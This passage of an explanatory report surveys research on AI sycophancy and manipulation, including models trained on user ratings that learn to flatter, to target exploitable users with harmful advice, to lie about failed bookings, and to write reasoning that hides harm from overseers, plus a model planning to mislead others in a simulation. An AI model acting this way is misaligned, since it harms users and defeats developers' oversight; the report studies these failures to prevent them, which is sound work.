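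The evidence that knowledge of individual users contributed is weaker. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase. The episode therefore better illustrates how training on approval can change a model's behaviour towards everyone than how it can affect the model's use of accurate knowledge about individual users.

None of the tests OpenAI required before the release measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but a trial that measures approval tends to favour a model that has learned to win approval. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

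The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, and this took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to invite some users to test models before release and to let people choose among several personalities. It said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight in training. That should help when people discover within weeks or months that advice was bad. It would not help someone like Alice, who remains satisfied with an assistant that soothes her worries about her diet.

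### How recent models score

Current models still tend to take the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and several versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024; the share of supporting arguments fell by only 0.24 percentage points a year.

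Other evidence suggests that sycophancy has grown. Vladimir Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes a Stanford study of how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three became worse, including the tendency to agree with users. The two results can both be true, because a model can agree more readily while offering the same balance of arguments.

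*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models in multi-turn conversations, 390 designed to reveal sycophancy and 110 to reveal coldness. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate of sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6-Astra failed 27.4% of the time, and five of the eight models failed in about half of the conversations or more. Rates in everyday use are probably lower, because these conversations were designed to elicit such failures.

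A prompt that told the models to put accuracy first reduced these failures sharply, to 7.4% for Gemini and 3.1% for GPT-6-Astra, and most of the remaining failures were mild. The habit is therefore not fixed, but the same prompt made all eight models fail the tests for coldness more often. The increase was significant for the five models shown in the table.

| Model | Coldness failures, ordinary prompt | Coldness failures, accuracy prompt |
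|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |

Grok was the least sycophantic model under the ordinary prompt and by far the coldest, so a low sycophancy score can partly reflect a lack of warmth. An accuracy prompt would make an assistant more likely to tell the baker that her customer numbers are wrong, but also more likely to ignore how much the plan means to her when it does. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-Astra stayed warm in most of the coldness tests even with that prompt, which suggests that models can become more accurate without losing most of their tact.

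## Can training teach a model to single out the users it can exploit?

If raters slightly prefer flattery, training on their approval can make a model flatter everyone more. A model that can tell its users apart could instead behave well with most people and badly with the few who reward bad behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call users "gameable" if a harmful or deceptive reply can lead them to give a good rating. In their simulations, a model learned to pick out such users even when they made up only 2% of the population.

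The experiments concern ratings from users. Companies have good reasons to train on these ratings, which are free, track satisfaction, and could help a model suit its replies to each person. But each rating comes with the user's messages, and often a stored profile, so a model can learn which tricks work on which users. When paid raters judge the replies, the model usually has no information about them and can learn only the tricks that work on raters in general.

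### How the simulated training worked

Williams and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of their conversations. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 openings for conversations with invented users, then repeated four steps:

1. The model replied to a fresh batch of these users.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
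3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

This algorithm needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which companies collect as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It can only reinforce strategies the model happens to try, and does not search for clever ones.

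The researchers built four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk, with users tempted by drugs, gambling or violence | Support for the temptation | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help, where the booking tool fails and the user can't see this | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the trip or carry on as if nothing had happened |
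| Advice for users unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and worsened as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medicine from her workplace to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan.

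Every user in these first experiments could be gamed. That is a reasonable assumption for bookings, because users can't see a failed tool call, but much less so for therapy, where many people would rate a hard truth higher than encouragement of a habit they want to break.

### Why accuracy matters

Suppose, as an invented example, that only 2% of users are gameable. An honest reply earns 0.5 from every user, while a harmful reply earns 1 from the gameable users and 0 from the rest.

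| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Always honest | 0.50 |
| Always harmful | 0.02 |
| Harmful to gameable users only | 0.51 |

If the model gives harmful replies to a share *t* of gameable users and a share *f* of the others, its average rating is

0.5 + 0.01t − 0.49f

Targeting therefore increases reward only if t is more than 49 times f. A model that catches 90% of gameable users must misjudge fewer than 2% of the rest. A harmful reply increases expected reward only when the model is more than 50% sure that the user is gameable. As the user model goes from poor to very good, the strategy that earns the most reward changes from honesty towards everyone to exploitation.

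Perfect targeting raises the average by only 0.01, which a developer watching overall satisfaction would hardly notice. Training can still teach a model to target gameable users because it works on individual conversations, and with those users the harmful reply scores twice as high as the honest one.

### Targeting 2% of users

Williams and colleagues tested this in the therapy setting. They gave each invented user a short profile, presented as the assistant's memory of earlier conversations. The profiles described gameable users as, for example, trusting the chatbot's advice too much, and other users as independent. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to respond appropriately to nearly everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell.

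The researchers compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. Attackers usually plant backdoors on purpose, but this behaviour arose from training on ordinary ratings.

The profiles described some users as gullible, which may have made it obvious which users the model could exploit. The researchers therefore tried other cues, in tests where the model could exploit half of the users.

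- **Favourite colour.** The profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with gullible ones. A description of someone as gullible may make a safety-trained model more careful at first.
- **No profile.** When the opening message gave little away, the model struggled to tell users apart after one message but had no trouble after two.
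- **Identical openings.** The model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.

These tests answer the objection that the model had to be told who was gullible, because it can use any trait that correlates with generous ratings. They are weaker evidence that a model could single out a small minority. In the last test, the model flagged gameable users at 3.75 times the rate of others. With the ratings in the illustration, exploiting the flagged users would greatly raise the average rating if half of all users were gameable, but would lower it from 0.5 to about 0.41 if only 2% were. Williams and colleagues expect the two rates to depend on how common gameable users are. A model facing a 2% minority would have to become far more selective, and these tests do not show that it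 could do so from conversation alone.

### Why safety data and filters fell short

The researchers first tried mixing general safety examples from HH-RLHF and a similar collection, PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. The examples were probably too different from the four settings to change the model's behaviour in them.

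The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter out conversations it classified as harmful before each round of training, however highly the user had rated them. The researchers gave it either a plain instruction, a written set of principles or a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best.

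In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover that they had no ticket if the model lied about a booking, but if they decide not to travel, they may never learn that there was an error.

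In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed subtle steering, although the researchers had instructed it to count hiding an error from the user as deception. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful. The remaining conversations included borderline replies, and the more indulgent ones presumably earned better ratings. The model may have learned from these to be more indulgent, then gone further than any of its training examples.

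The illustration helps explain why filtering can produce subtler behaviour. If a safety score took 0.3 off every harmful reply, the model would have to flag gameable users at more than 196 times the rate of others before targeting them increased its reward. With a deduction of 0.5, targeting would not increase its reward at any accuracy. But for harm that the safety score misses, the threshold is still 49 times, so training favours that kind of harm.

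### Why standard tests missed the problem

The researchers also ran the trained models through two public sycophancy tests from 2023 and a test of offensive language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model's answers to quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The other checks whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a maths solution becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. Training often barely changed the scores, even when it included only gameable users. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

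The tests contained no sign that a user was gameable, so they did not trigger the harmful behaviour, even though it had spread beyond its original setting. The model trained to give risky advice, for instance, also lied about bookings. Adding safety data made the behaviour even harder to detect. It improved the therapy model's scores but did little to reduce the harm, so a developer could have mistaken it for a safer model.

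Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training. A developer could also repeat the standard tests with real users' stored profiles in the prompt. That might expose crude targeting, but a judge that fails to detect gentle discouragement in training would probably miss it in testing too.

### Reasoning that justifies the harm

To study the reasoning behind the harmful replies, the researchers asked a therapy model trained on users of whom 10% were gameable to write out its thoughts before answering, which it had not done in training. They tested the model on the same user twice, once with the traits of a gameable user and once without.

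With the gameable version, the model's reasoning almost always described the harmful reply as good for the user. One invented restaurant owner had gone three days without methamphetamine and asked whether a small dose might get him through the week. The reasoning focused on his need to stay alert and keep his job. In other cases it included plans to deceive users for their own good, and in rare cases it stated a harmful aim without mentioning their welfare.

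Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after people's habit of building elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that such reasoning increased during training in all five tasks they studied.

This is weak evidence that the models intended to manipulate anyone. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its reply, and the researchers describe their prompt, which told the model to keep questioning its motives, as very extreme. But whether or not the models intended it, developers can't rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch manipulation, because the reasoning can express concern for the user's welfare even when the advice harms them.

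### Do the results apply to real products?

The most serious objection is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails. They reply that repeatedly releasing harmful models to real people would be costly and perhaps unethical, and that their argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful replies. Users might do so because they like validation, the damage comes later, they cannot see what the assistant did, or they want to corrupt it. The researchers also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which standard training on human feedback taught models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

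Later evidence suggests that a small group of real users does reward replies that may harm them, as the simulations assumed. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or by scripting every message to a romantic partner. In Claude's user feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The study measured only potential harm, and it does not show that Claude had learned to single out such users.

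The models were also small. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They expect stronger training methods to make manipulation more effective. Today's leading models are far more capable, so they should be better at recognising gameable users, but their safety training may also be harder to undo. The experiments can't show which matters more.

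Perhaps the biggest difference is that companies rarely train on user ratings alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart reactions that users gave to about one message in a thousand. A reward model predicted how likely a message was to get a heart, and the researchers combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

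| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tended to give hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, so the model learned to say goodbye too early. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to a refusal. The researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

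A second Meta team, which built social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, was more cautious. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) concluded that models of user signals were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning. People often gave a thumbs up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so a model of those ratings learned to favour flattery. The share of positive ratings also varied by type of conversation, so a reward model could score well by recognising romantic role-play, for example, without judging the reply. A reward model based on user traffic also rated one version of the chatbot, V12, above its predecessor more than 70% of the time, but real engagement fell. For these reasons, the team used the signals only to help choose training examples, and treated a preference rate above 65% as a warning.

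In both Meta projects, training on real users' ratings taught the model, or risked teaching it, something its designers did not want. The projects also show that companies notice crude failures and limit the weight they give to user ratings. Neither project tested whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently, and a count of goodbyes or an average engagement figure would not show whether it did. But their reward models took the conversation as input along with the reply, so they could in principle reward different behaviour with different people.

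### Changing what users want

The gameable users in these simulations were ready to reward harmful replies from the start. A system could also raise its ratings by changing what people want, so that they become easier to please.

Carroll and colleagues, whose 2024 paper supplied the examples of Alice and Bob in the first section, describe this problem mathematically. They write a person's state of mind as θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and they let the system's actions change θ as well as the outside world. A recommender that learns from clicks over H steps then in effect maximises

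R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + … + R(step H, judged by θ_H)

where each θ is the user's state of mind at that step. The system can increase this sum by serving the user as she is, or by moving her to a state of mind that scores its actions more generously. The sum treats both as equally good.

The number of steps matters a great deal. Converting Bob, for example, increased the total reward only in runs longer than two steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the user has two possible states of mind and the change can't be reversed. If the system can earn a higher average reward after changing the user than it ever could otherwise, then over a long enough period the best policy is to make the change, however much reward is lost at first.

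Short-sighted systems have a different problem, because they have no incentive to avoid clickbait, which attracts clicks immediately but erodes trust later. This is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. A chatbot can also influence people within a single reply if they rate it after reading it. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten turns, but the training was unstable and produced no more harm than training over one or two turns.

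Judging every outcome by the user's original preferences does not reliably prevent influence either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, change his preferences along the way, and keep him writing poetry even though he is miserable.

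### From simulated recommenders to deployed systems

The idea came from research on recommender systems, which choose videos, posts or products for people. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard learning algorithm learned by trial and error to increase its reward by recommending content that shifted simulated users' tastes.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how recommenders shift users' tastes and tried to prevent those shifts. They represented a user's tastes as a direction on a circle and made simulated users more predictable when their tastes pointed in some directions than in others. Predictable users are easier to please, so the recommender could do better by shifting users' tastes toward those directions. The table compares how much users valued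 the chosen items given their tastes at the time with how much they would have valued them given their original tastes.

| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| The same, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but it drove almost everyone's tastes to the same region, and users ended up with items they would originally have found worthless. The penalised version also had to serve users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, and it got less engagement as a result.

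To predict these shifts, the researchers trained a user model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. It was accurate enough to rank the recommenders correctly before anyone deployed them. Developers can therefore use the same knowledge that lets a system change people's tastes to predict that it will. However, the researchers had designed the simulation so that changing tastes would be rewarded, and they had to assume a rule for how tastes determine choices. The results show that such influence can arise but don't measure how often it does.

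Evidence from deployed systems is much thinner. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained on real users' responses. It says these responses directly reflect people's preferences and so reduce the risk of reward hacking. In a live test, this training raised watch time by 0.61%. But if a recommender can change what people like, watch time will rise whether it serves their existing tastes or creates new ones.

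The study of Claude conversations comes closer to observing change in people. Sharma and colleagues found users who appeared to adopt conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and who then acted on them. Others sent messages Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The risk of distortion was generally higher when users showed signs of vulnerability. In the feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, and a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

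These cases mostly concern beliefs and actions, and the researchers saw each conversation separately, so they could not track how one person's wishes changed over months. A direct test would record what people want before they start using an assistant, assign them to versions with different training, and ask them again later. Ratings cannot replace this test, because someone whose wishes have moved towards what the assistant offers will also rate it highly.

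## What else in training and design decides whether the knowledge serves the user?

Approval ratings can turn an assistant into a flatterer, and so can developers' choices about its tone, the text it learns from, when people judge its replies and what it may remember. These choices affect how the assistant uses what it knows about a person, sometimes in ways nobody intended.

### Training a model to sound warm

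The most careful test of the effect of tone is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a friendlier tone, with more empathy and validating language. They told it to keep the exact meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself and two sizes of Llama 3.1, to imitate the rewritten replies. Nobody rated the models' answers, so this training could not reward them for winning approval.

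The warm models nevertheless made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task.

| Type of question | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

The average increase in error rate was 7.4 points, after controls for model and task. It grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals.

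A message that expresses sadness gives a model accurate information about its user. A good assistant might use it to choose gentler words, but the warm models also became more likely to give a sad person a wrong answer. If the baker mentioned that she had been feeling low, a warm assistant might be less likely to correct her customer numbers, even though it had read her mood correctly.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the warm models' errors. Warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So fine-tuning itself doesn't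 explain the errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth.

One possible reason is that people often avoid contradicting someone they want to comfort, so a model that learns warm language from human writing may also learn to avoid contradicting people, though the experiment does not test this directly. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Making models colder would have a drawback, since people who are upset may need some comfort before they can take in a correction. Commercial developers use more elaborate training than this experiment did, which may reduce the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. The earlier finding that some recent models stay warm when prompted to be accurate is encouraging.

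### What a model expects of people

When a conversation contains few clues about the user, a model has to rely on what it has learned to expect of people in general. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) changed those expectations and measured the effects. They generated four sets of about 12,000 documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads, all based on the same 1,625 scenarios of people using AI.

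The sets differed only in the motive they gave most users. In one scenario, researchers use an assistant to survey a field. Depending on the set, they do this to make findings available to the public, to advance their own careers, just to complete the survey, or to mislead funders by leaving out contrary evidence. Kumar and colleagues trained separate copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on each set.

The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more than 2%. The researchers also placed five earlier requests before an ambiguous one, to suggest that the user had either a helpful or an exploitative purpose. This changed how often the other copies attributed bad intentions by 26 to 29 percentage points, but made no difference to the copy trained on exploitative users.

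The suspicious copy received the lowest sycophancy scores of all the copies, even though it was more likely than the others to assume that people asking for advice wanted validation. In the steering experiments described earlier, that assumption had made models more sycophantic. But when a user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a car repair, this copy described her as using the task for "emotional leverage". Assuming that someone wants validation evidently leads to flattery only if the model is also inclined to provide it.

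Low sycophancy did not mean the suspicious copy served users well. It gave less help than the original model with harmless requests and more with malicious ones. It also showed almost no preference for tasks that benefited the user over tasks that benefited someone else.

The researchers tested trust with a simple game. The model had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received three times that amount and could return part of it. In one version, the model first saw a record of ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little. In another, a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

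| Copy trained on | Sent to an exploitative person | Sent when a device decided |
|---|---|---|
| Users who help others | $4.30 | $5.40 |
| Users who exploit others | $0.08 | $7.19 |

The second copy's distrust was therefore aimed at people, not just a reluctance to take a financial risk. Another model, OLMo 3.1, also sent more when a device decided, but its copy trained on helpful users did too, which makes the contrast less clear for that model.

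Training on descriptions of bad users also made the model itself behave badly. In a simulation, four ordinary copies of the model and one trained on descriptions of exploitative users shared a lake whose fish stock doubled each month, up to a limit. They exhausted the lake within a year in all 15 runs. In the first month of every run, the exploitative copy wrote a plan in its private notes to mislead the others.

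Developers cannot avoid this problem just by filling the training data with examples of kind people. The copy trained on helpful users still sent $4.30 to someone who had repeatedly exploited others. Groups made up only of these copies preserved the lake for a year in 6 of 15 runs, while groups of the original model did so in all 5 of their runs. A model needs realistic expectations of people, and it needs to revise them when it learns about a particular person.

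Real training data are also much more mixed than these documents. But even when exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their description of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone. Kumar and colleagues point out that companies publish reports on how people use and misuse AI, and that later models may learn from those reports.

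### When models do not use what they infer

A model may infer something about a user without the inference affecting its answer. In a small, informal test in 2026, two invented users asked GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 the same salary question. One user had first mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other had mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Gemini later estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000, but its salary advice had differed by only about 2%. Claude showed the same general pattern, and GPT declined to estimate an income.

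Requests for books and travel ideas gave different results. The models recommended more romance novels in response to a cheerful message with emojis, and more science fiction and thrillers in response to a blunt one. They may have guessed the user's gender from the style, or they may have treated the style itself as evidence of taste. The test used few prompts, so it only suggests that models use their inferences more freely for matters of taste than for questions where different treatment could look like discrimination.

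Larger studies support the broader point that the type of question matters, though none tests this exact explanation. Kelley and Riedl found that personal details made nine models' moral judgements warmer without changing whom they blamed. But Chen and colleagues found that raising a user's apparent socioeconomic status in smaller models made those models recommend more expensive items.

Ignoring an inference about a user is sometimes a mistake. A person's wealth should not affect what an employer pays for a job, so it makes sense to give rich and poor users the same salary advice. But someone who says she can't afford heating needs a different household budget from someone who skis in Aspen. A rule based only on topic would miss this difference, because salaries and budgets are both financial questions.

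### Feedback after the outcome is known

People who rate advice immediately have to predict how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters a simulated outcome first. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has four steps:

1. A user talks to the assistant and makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
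2. A separate language model simulates what happens next.
3. The user or another evaluator sees this outcome and then rates the conversation.
4. Developers train the assistant on these ratings.

The reasoning behind the method depends on who predicts the outcome. If U(s) is how good outcome s is for the user and p(s) is its probability, the expected value of the advice is

Σₛ p(s) · U(s)

With immediate feedback, p(s) is what the user believes after the conversation, so the assistant can raise the score by making her too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, p(s) comes from the simulator, and the assistant's claims cannot distort it if the simulator isn't given the conversation.

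Suppose a customer needs an 8K television, but none of the models for sale is 8K. Buying a suitable one at the lowest price would be worth 1 to her, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely claims that the cheapest model is 8K and she is 90% sure it's true, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The honest answer leads her to buy nothing and scores 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. If she gives feedback after learning that the television is unsuitable, the lie scores −1 and honesty scores higher.

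Liang and colleagues first tried this with simulated customers. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customers could learn about them only by asking. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the real value of the customers' choices fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose.

Two hundred people then tested two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on simulated customers' immediate ratings and the other on their hindsight ratings. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement, and they rated the assistant before and after learning whether their choice met it. Those who had bought a product could then return it.

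| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a company worried about losing customers, because it shows that choices got much better while immediate satisfaction barely fell. A developer who looked only at the immediate satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant.

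Hindsight training on shopping conversations seems to have slightly reduced sycophancy elsewhere. On a separate benchmark where lower scores are better, the hindsight version scored 0.667, compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the version trained on immediate ratings. These differences are much smaller than those in the shopping task.

It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but it would be much harder to simulate a year of trading at the baker's shop. Training with a simulator that overestimated the number of customers would make the assistant too optimistic as well. The assistant would have no incentive to deceive the baker, but its advice could still be wrong. Hindsight also doesn't help much with people like Alice, whose preferences have changed.

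Using real outcomes would avoid the simulator's mistakes. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when it detects a related event. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might get the second prompt after a booking confirmation arrives by email. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 of 182 conversations a second time. When they revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources.

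The change in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence because there were eight participants and they rated several qualities. The extension also did not train any model. One drawback of the approach is that collecting later judgements can require access to people's browsing and email. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept browsing records on the user's computer and asked permission to upload only those from the relevant period. A company that collected such records without similar limits would gain a more detailed user model, which it could also use to exploit people.

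Developers can also predict users' later behaviour instead of waiting for it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a method that predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods, so that developers can reward some and penalise others. Meta's chatbot, by contrast, had learned from a single reaction, the heart. Using several signals would help developers notice when one improves at the expense of the rest, but they would still have to decide which behaviours are good for the user.

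### Correcting for what evaluators wrongly believe

A system that pursues high ratings by any means can exploit an evaluator's mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose using knowledge of those beliefs instead to learn what the evaluator values. Their method treats a rating as a judgment of what the evaluator thought the system did, which may differ from what it actually did.

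An early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball illustrates the problem. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if it had grasped it. Training on these ratings rewards the hand for appearing to grasp the ball. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can infer that people value actually grasping the ball and reward that instead.

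In the mathematical version, a person values certain features of the system's behaviour. Let R be the value of each feature, b how strongly the evaluator believes it is present and a how strongly it is actually present. Then

rating = Σ b · R

true value = Σ a · R

If developers know the ratings and the beliefs, they can solve the first equation for R and use the result in the second.

Suppose an evaluator gives a working computer program 3 points without noticing its security hole. She gives another working program −2 because she notices a hole in it. Working code must therefore be worth 3 to her and a security hole −5. Developers can then calculate that the first program is also worth −2 to her, although she rated it 3.

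The calculation fails if she never notices security holes. Her ratings would then contain no information about how much she dislikes security holes, and the inferred values could even reward them. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples she sees cover every possible combination of features. She may misunderstand some examples as long as others reveal what she values.

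The baker's high rating for empty praise therefore need not count in favour of such praise. If she believed that the praise reflected a careful check of her customer numbers, the rating shows that she values careful checks. An accurate model of her false belief would help developers train an assistant to check the numbers carefully.

Finding out what people believe is difficult. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact list of someone's concepts if they have a richer set of features that can represent both that person's concepts and beliefs. They suggest taking these features from the activations of a capable language model, perhaps after prompting it to think like a typical evaluator. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a prompt that changes what a model writes may not change its internal representations in the same way. The paper contains no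 experiments with real evaluators. An assistant trained this way might also learn to exploit cases where developers had misjudged people's beliefs, much as it can learn to exploit a reward model.

### Written rules against flattery and manipulation

AI companies also state in writing how their models should treat users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* tells its models not to flatter people or change their position just to agree. It also forbids them to steer users towards an agenda of their own, whether by psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rejects flattery, and also rejects persuasion that exploits psychological weaknesses. It allows users to rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection, which resembles the informed-endorsement test. It also treats it as a warning sign if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing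 how it is influencing someone.

Such rules can shape training as well as inform the public, because developers can reward replies that follow them. The rules may also conflict with each other. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI wants its models to be empathetic and engaging, and that Anthropic wants Claude to have a warm relationship with users. Their experiment shows that training for warmth can make a model less likely to correct people, even if the instruction to be honest is still in place.

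The evidence on whether models follow these rules is mixed. The *Model Spec* already warned against sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. In the more recent *FIGS* tests, GPT-6-Astra became much less sycophantic when a prompt told it to put accuracy first, so it could follow the rule better than it did by default.

A model may also follow instructions from the company that deploys it over rules against manipulation. In the e-book experiment, OpenAI and Anthropic models were among those that promoted sponsored books and hid their intent when told to, though the pooled results don't show how much each model complied.

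None of these tests compares a model trained with a rule against the same model trained without it, so they can't show how much the rules help. A written rule at least gives outsiders a standard for judging a model's behaviour. The company would also have to change the rule publicly if it wanted, for example, to allow flattery in a companion app.

### Limiting what an assistant remembers

Developers could withhold information about users from the assistant, so that it has less to exploit. This should work best against behaviour that depends on stored facts, such as repeating a user's old mistake or slanting explanations towards her politics. In Williams and colleagues' experiment in which 2% of users were gameable, deleting the stored profiles would have removed the cue the model used to identify those users.

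But a lot of information comes from the conversation itself. The warm models became less accurate after just one sad sentence. When gameable users were common, the model in Williams and colleagues' tests could often recognise them without a profile. Deleting memories would also not affect praise that an assistant gives to everyone.

The main objection is that forgetting removes good tailoring along with bad. The baker would have to explain again that she works alone and can't open before nine, or the assistant might recommend a plan that needs three employees. The loss can be severe. Pulipaka and colleagues' filter, for example, made models miss almost every helpful memory. Users may also want an assistant to remember an allergy or a disability so they don't have to mention it each time.

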